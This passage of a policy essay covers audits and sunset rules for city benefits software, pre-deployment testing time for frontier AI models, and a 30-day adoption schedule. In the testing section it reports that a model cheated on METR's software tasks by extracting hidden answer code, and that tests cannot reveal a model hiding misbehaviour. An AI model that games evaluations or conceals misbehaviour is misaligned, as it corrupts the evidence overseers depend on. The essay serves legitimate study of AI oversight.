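A limited launch fails if nobody holds the second review, and by the time it is due, the software will have users who would miss it. A pilot can become a way to avoid the rules, as when Immigration and Customs Enforcement moved a licence plate reader that was already in use back to "pilot". The safest arrangement is a permission that expires, so that the software stops unless someone has signed a new one by that date.

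### Publishing assessments and auditing some at random

A city can also use the earlier example of a manager choosing between a late assessment and a thin one to work out how many audits it needs. The reprimand for a missed hazard was three times as bad as the one for lateness but came only one time in five. A thin assessment stops being the safer choice for the manager once the chance of discovery passes one in three.

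If an auditor who re-examines an assessment finds 80% of the missed hazards, auditing 21% of assessments would be enough. For the city, that means auditing two of its nine systems, as long as the manager can't predict which two. Halving the reprimand for lateness would also work and would cost nothing.

Conover and Ellig want outside experts to review federal analyses, backed by random audits. They argue that without someone checking, staff have little reason to act on the experts' suggestions. They also want agencies to publish their analysis of a problem and the possible solutions before writing the rule, when outsiders could still change it. Cohen and colleagues mention earlier proposals to time audits deliberately and allow grace periods around deadlines. The city could draw more of its audits from assessments finished in the last week before a deadline.

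Second reviews and publication duties have a mixed record. New York's state comptroller found potential problems in hiring audits that the city's own department had missed, which shows that a second review can help. But some employers there did not publish their audits. A duty to publish works badly when an honest result would be expensive for the employer and nobody checks who has failed to publish.

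Penalties can also backfire, because a manager who will be punished for every hazard the auditor finds has a reason to describe the software vaguely. It would be better to punish managers for leaving out a test the city requires or making up a result, and to go easier on those who looked properly and missed something.

### Guaranteeing outside testers a minimum time

AI companies often let outside organisations test a new model before its release, but usually give them little time. The blogger miclchen collected the published figures on testing time up to April 2026 in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, using Claude Opus 4.6 for the research and spot-checking the results. The table combines some of these figures with two more recent cases from METR.

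| Model and release date | Outside tester | Time for testing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | METR | 10 working days |
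| Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | METR | 10 working days |

Companies don't always publish these figures, so the table may not be typical. The version that outsiders test can also differ from the one the company releases.

The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 working days as appropriate for most risks and methods. None of the tests in the table lasted that long. METR received its first version of GPT-5 four weeks before the release, which was nearly enough time, but it reported three weeks of work.

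Testers have described what they couldn't do in the time available. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive people, gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because developing the necessary experiments would have taken too long. METR (2026) ran 38 of its hardest software tasks on Claude Mythos 5 to quickly set an upper limit on the model's abilities. The model did too well for the tasks to set a limit, and METR said it would need to develop harder tasks. METR instead relied on the general trend in AI abilities and a small amount of information from Anthropic.

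METR called its tests of the two September models preliminary and relied heavily on Anthropic for evidence. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) drew mainly on scores from 212 benchmarks that Anthropic supplied, a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic employee, and used its own tests as a supplement. METR (2026) says in its Opus 5.5 report that it did not check whether Anthropic had complied with any threshold in Anthropic's policies.

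More time would not fix every problem with an assessment. METR tried to estimate how long a software task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task would take a person. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the answer. METR's estimate was about 11 hours if it counted cheating as failure, more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success, and 71 hours, with a range from 13 to 11,400 hours, if it left those attempts out. Extra time would have helped only if METR had spent it building tasks that were harder to cheat on.

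METR also thinks that no test of this kind can show whether a model has learned to hide its misbehaviour, because that would take deep access to the company's internal systems. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the finished model come too late, since a model can do serious harm inside the company long before release. Apollo wants outside evaluators to work inside AI companies with the same access as employees.

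OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo, on 16 November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but says they fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September. METR's own work supports the idea that access matters more than the time available. Its summary on Claude Mythos 5.2 (METR, 2026) contains observations from 23 September, but it refers readers to the October assessment for METR's broader view. The October assessment used far more internal information.

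A minimum testing time doesn't help a tester who gets no access. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) covered reports in September that the UK AI Security Institute wouldn't get to test the companies' new models. The institute did later test a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, according to its December paper *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, so any refusal didn't last. But as long as testing is voluntary, a company that dislikes a 20-day minimum can choose not to invite the tester.

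In November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a law that would make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, describes this part of the plan as a speed limit. The wait would apply inside the company, before the release, which answers part of Apollo's objection. If the company let testers in at the start, they would also have roughly four to six times as long as the two weeks (ten working days) that METR had for each of the September models.

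Nobody has tried a wait like this, so there is no evidence on whether 60 days is enough. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks it is far too short because making superintelligent AI safe would take many years of slower development and an agreement with China. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. They disagree mostly about how hard the safety problem is, and a longer testing period wouldn't settle that.

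### A schedule for 30 days

Suppose the state gives the city a grant on condition that it adopts the benefits software within 30 days. If day 1 is a Monday, the city has 22 working days. The European code's 20 days for testing would take up nearly all of them, so the outside tester, perhaps from a university, gets ten.

| Day | What people do | If it doesn't happen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The director signs a rule that investigators can't use the ranking without a finished review | The city doesn't sign the contract |
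| 2 | The manager, an investigator and the tenants' group list the hazards and pick the two gravest | Every hazard that could stop a payment counts as grave |
| 3–5 | The manager borrows the common part of another city's assessment, and the vendor sends its test results | A missing result counts as a failed test |
| 8–19 | The outside tester runs the software on last year's closed claims and sends the privacy officer results as they come | The software runs silently from day 30 |
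| 12 | The manager, tester, officer and director discuss the problems so far | The officer writes to the director instead |
| 15–22 | The city publishes a four-page draft and takes comments | The software runs silently from day 30 |
| 23–25 | The officer reviews the final version | The software runs silently from day 30 |
| 26 | The director decides and publishes the reasons | The software runs silently from day 30 |
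| 30 | The software goes live for 4,000 households, and payments continue until an investigator finds evidence of fraud | The software runs silently |
| 90 | The officer and director hold the second review | The software stops |

The silent run lets the city meet the grant's condition if the state accepts that software counts as adopted when it ranks claims without affecting anyone. The city should get the state's agreement in writing on day 1. If the state refuses, the director will be under great pressure to approve the software on day 26, and the officer's review will matter much less.

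The manager has 60 hours for the assessment. Sorting the hazards takes four hours, checking the borrowed text takes six and filling in the form takes 12. Of the remaining 38 hours, the manager spends 15 on each grave hazard and two on each minor one. In the search calculation, this gives a 78% chance of finding each grave hazard. Dividing the 38 hours equally among all the hazards would give 47%.

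Even so, there is a 40% chance that the manager misses at least one of the two. The outside tester should catch some of what the manager misses, but the city can't know how much. The city therefore continues every payment during the first 60 days and chooses the 4,000 households at random, so that they include seasonal workers as well as pensioners. On day 90, the officer counts the flagged families whose claims turned out to be honest, grouped by how they earn their living.
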